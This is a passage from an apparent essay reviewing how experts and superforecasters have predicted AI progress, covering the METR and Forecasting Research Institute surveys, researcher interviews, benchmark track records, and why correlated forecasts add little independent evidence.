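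The panel's expectations of AI's impact have risen slowly. Its members rate the impact they expect by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Over roughly the same period, the longest time horizon METR had measured grew from a little over two hours to at least 16 hours.

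### Six years of progress in two

Few surveys have asked directly whether automated research would speed up AI progress. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that put the question to eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

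That would mean progress three times as fast. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year in the earlier period, it would have grown a millionfold in six years. To grow that much in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold each year.

| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

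METR concluded that evidence of AI succeeding at month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the AI experts. Almost all of the change was in the superforecasters' forecasts, perhaps because the experts already expected AI to reach that level. Evidence of AI beating people on a set of day-long research tasks would not have changed either group's forecasts much, since many already expected that by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the AI experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

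The groups also disagreed about events outside the laboratory. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of global energy use within a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probabilities were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean AGI, while superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit its effects.

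With only eight experts, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth answers in order, so it could move noticeably if one person changed their answer. METR calls the results only suggestive. It chose the experts for their experience in AI research or forecasting and says they do not represent the field.

Recent evidence suggests that 8% was too low, and perhaps 20% was too. Growth in Epoch AI's public index almost doubled in April 2024, and by METR's main benchmark estimate, Anthropic's pace nearly doubled again after October 2025. Multiplying the two gives about 3.6 times the rate before April 2024, above the threefold threshold. However, the index may not track effective compute closely, Anthropic is only one company, and the faster pace would have to last for two years.

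### What AI researchers told interviewers

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly thought steady improvement would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Across all groups, 11 participants named compute as a possible limit and five named data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

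Participants offered several explanations for the divide. People at the companies had seen earlier objections fail and regularly discussed recursive self-improvement, with their leaders' encouragement. But companies also attract believers and have investors to impress. In academia, one participant said, raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants generally said their colleagues shared their views, so the seven researchers from a handful of frontier companies should count as fewer than seven independent opinions, and the academics should be discounted in the same way.

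Participants also named milestones that would change their minds. Several mentioned time horizons, and one guessed that 40 hours was about five doublings away. The best models reached roughly that level on METR's tasks by November 2026, only about 14 months later. But AI at Anthropic still needed people for the hardest advances, so reaching the milestone meant less than some participants had hoped.

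### Mostly too slow

The best-documented record comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions with known answers. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

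| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general distrust of new technology does not explain the error. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

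*AI Forecasting* (2023) describes an earlier exercise in which paid forecasters also underestimated AI progress. They predicted scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and in the first year the actual scores were far above what nearly all of them had thought likely.

LEAP's forecasts have followed the same pattern. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. It did so by solving five of only 15 problems, so luck could have played a part. In the spring of 2026, experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey ended.

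The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that would be about a 4% chance for 2026, the year it happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand published AI researchers, the median date for solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054.

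Todd (2026) cites that survey in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review of 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Todd thinks readers would have done well to assume that whatever those leaders predicted for six months ahead would take six to 18 months.

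*AI 2027* was also somewhat too fast, but Todd still ranks it among the most accurate forecasts.

### Forecasters who came close

Some groups did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025. Most found the survey through the social media posts and newsletter of the AI Digest, which ran it, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

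| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
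| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were roughly right about benchmarks but far too low on revenue. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey used an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

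The forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. Todd says he and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Forecasters have therefore tended to underestimate how quickly AI's capabilities and revenue would grow, but there is no sign yet that they have underestimated the pace of change in society. This record does not justify moving the predicted dates of social changes earlier.

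Accuracy on short-range questions is also little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk by 2100. People can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether high scores lead to automated research.

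Simple extrapolation did surprisingly well in the 2022 tournament, where individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that just continued the current trend. But forecasters still have to decide which trend to continue. In 2025, they had to choose between the slow growth of earlier years and the faster growth since 2024, and Todd often put his numbers about halfway between the two. In January 2026, Cotra similarly took the time horizon that the long-run trend implied for the end of the year, just under 20 hours, and raised it to 24. Both would have done better to follow the recent trend, but neither could have been sure of that then. Anyone extrapolating from Anthropic's pace since October 2025 faces the same choice with only a year of data.

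### Why agreement adds little

Averaging forecasts usually helps because individual mistakes partly cancel. In the 2022 tournament, the groups' median forecasts were considerably more accurate than those of typical members. Averaging does not remove shared mistakes, however, so if most participants wrongly assume that AI progress will soon slow down, their average forecast will contain that error.

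Statisticians can express this as the number of independent forecasters that a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Five forecasters are equivalent to 5 independent ones if ρ is 0, to 1.7 if ρ is 0.5, and to 1.2 if ρ is 0.8. If ρ is 0.5, even a thousand forecasters are equivalent to no more than 2 independent ones.

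Nobody has measured ρ for the forecasts of November 2026, but it is probably high. Lifland and colleagues based their update on METR's estimate, Patel cites the same estimate first, and Mowshowitz describes Christiano's talks as a reaction to it. If METR overestimated the acceleration or AI's share of it, all of these forecasts are too early for the same reason.

The forecasters also talk to each other. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on much of his essay. Patel interviewed Christiano the same month, and Mowshowitz then discussed all of them in one post.

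Even official assessments draw on some of the same people. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concluded that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. The writing group included Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Anson Ho, who have all published on intelligence explosions, and Lifland was an informal reviewer.

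Correlated forecasts can still be right. Several careful people changed their minds in response to the same report, which is some evidence that it contains no obvious mistake. Patel's case also rests partly on AI's results in mathematics, which would stand even if METR were wrong about Anthropic. The later dates deserve similar caution, because superforecasters agreed with each other in 2022 and were wrong about AI, and LEAP's panelists may share the same assumptions.

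### Too late, or too far

Mowshowitz complains that forecasters should have moved their dates before METR's report. They can check this with arithmetic, because their probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing the new evidence.

Suppose a forecaster in October thought a SAR in 2027 was 60% likely if METR found a large acceleration from AI, and 15% likely otherwise. If they gave that finding a 40% chance, their overall forecast should already have been 33%. If they gave it only a 4% chance, about what the AI Futures Project's August model implied, their forecast should have been about 17%. Raising it to 60% after the finding would then be consistent, and any mistake would have been in the 4% estimate.

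That figure does look low for the acceleration itself, since Anthropic had published signs of one in April. Mowshowitz's argument about the cause is weaker, because Anthropic had credited people with the advances behind Mythos Preview, and until November outsiders had little independent evidence that AI had caused most of the speed-up.

He also worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one serious possibility. METR itself would not have been surprised by an acceleration of only 1.3. The GPT-5 episode is another reason for caution, because a conclusion drawn from one summer's models looked doubtful within six months. Forecasters have recently expected slower progress on benchmarks than occurred, but some older predictions of machines that surpass people were much too early. In 1965, Good thought such a machine would probably exist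 before the end of the twentieth century.

The two complaints are compatible, because a forecaster could have been too late in August and still have moved too far in November, for instance by going from 15% to 80% when the evidence supported 45%. The track record supports Mowshowitz's first complaint for near-term capabilities, where people have repeatedly expected too little. There is much less evidence on the second, because nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of what happens after AI automates its own research. Whether or not these complaints are right, Mowshowitz thinks any plan that assumes superintelligence will not arrive in 2027 is bad, and so is any plan that fails if it arrives later.
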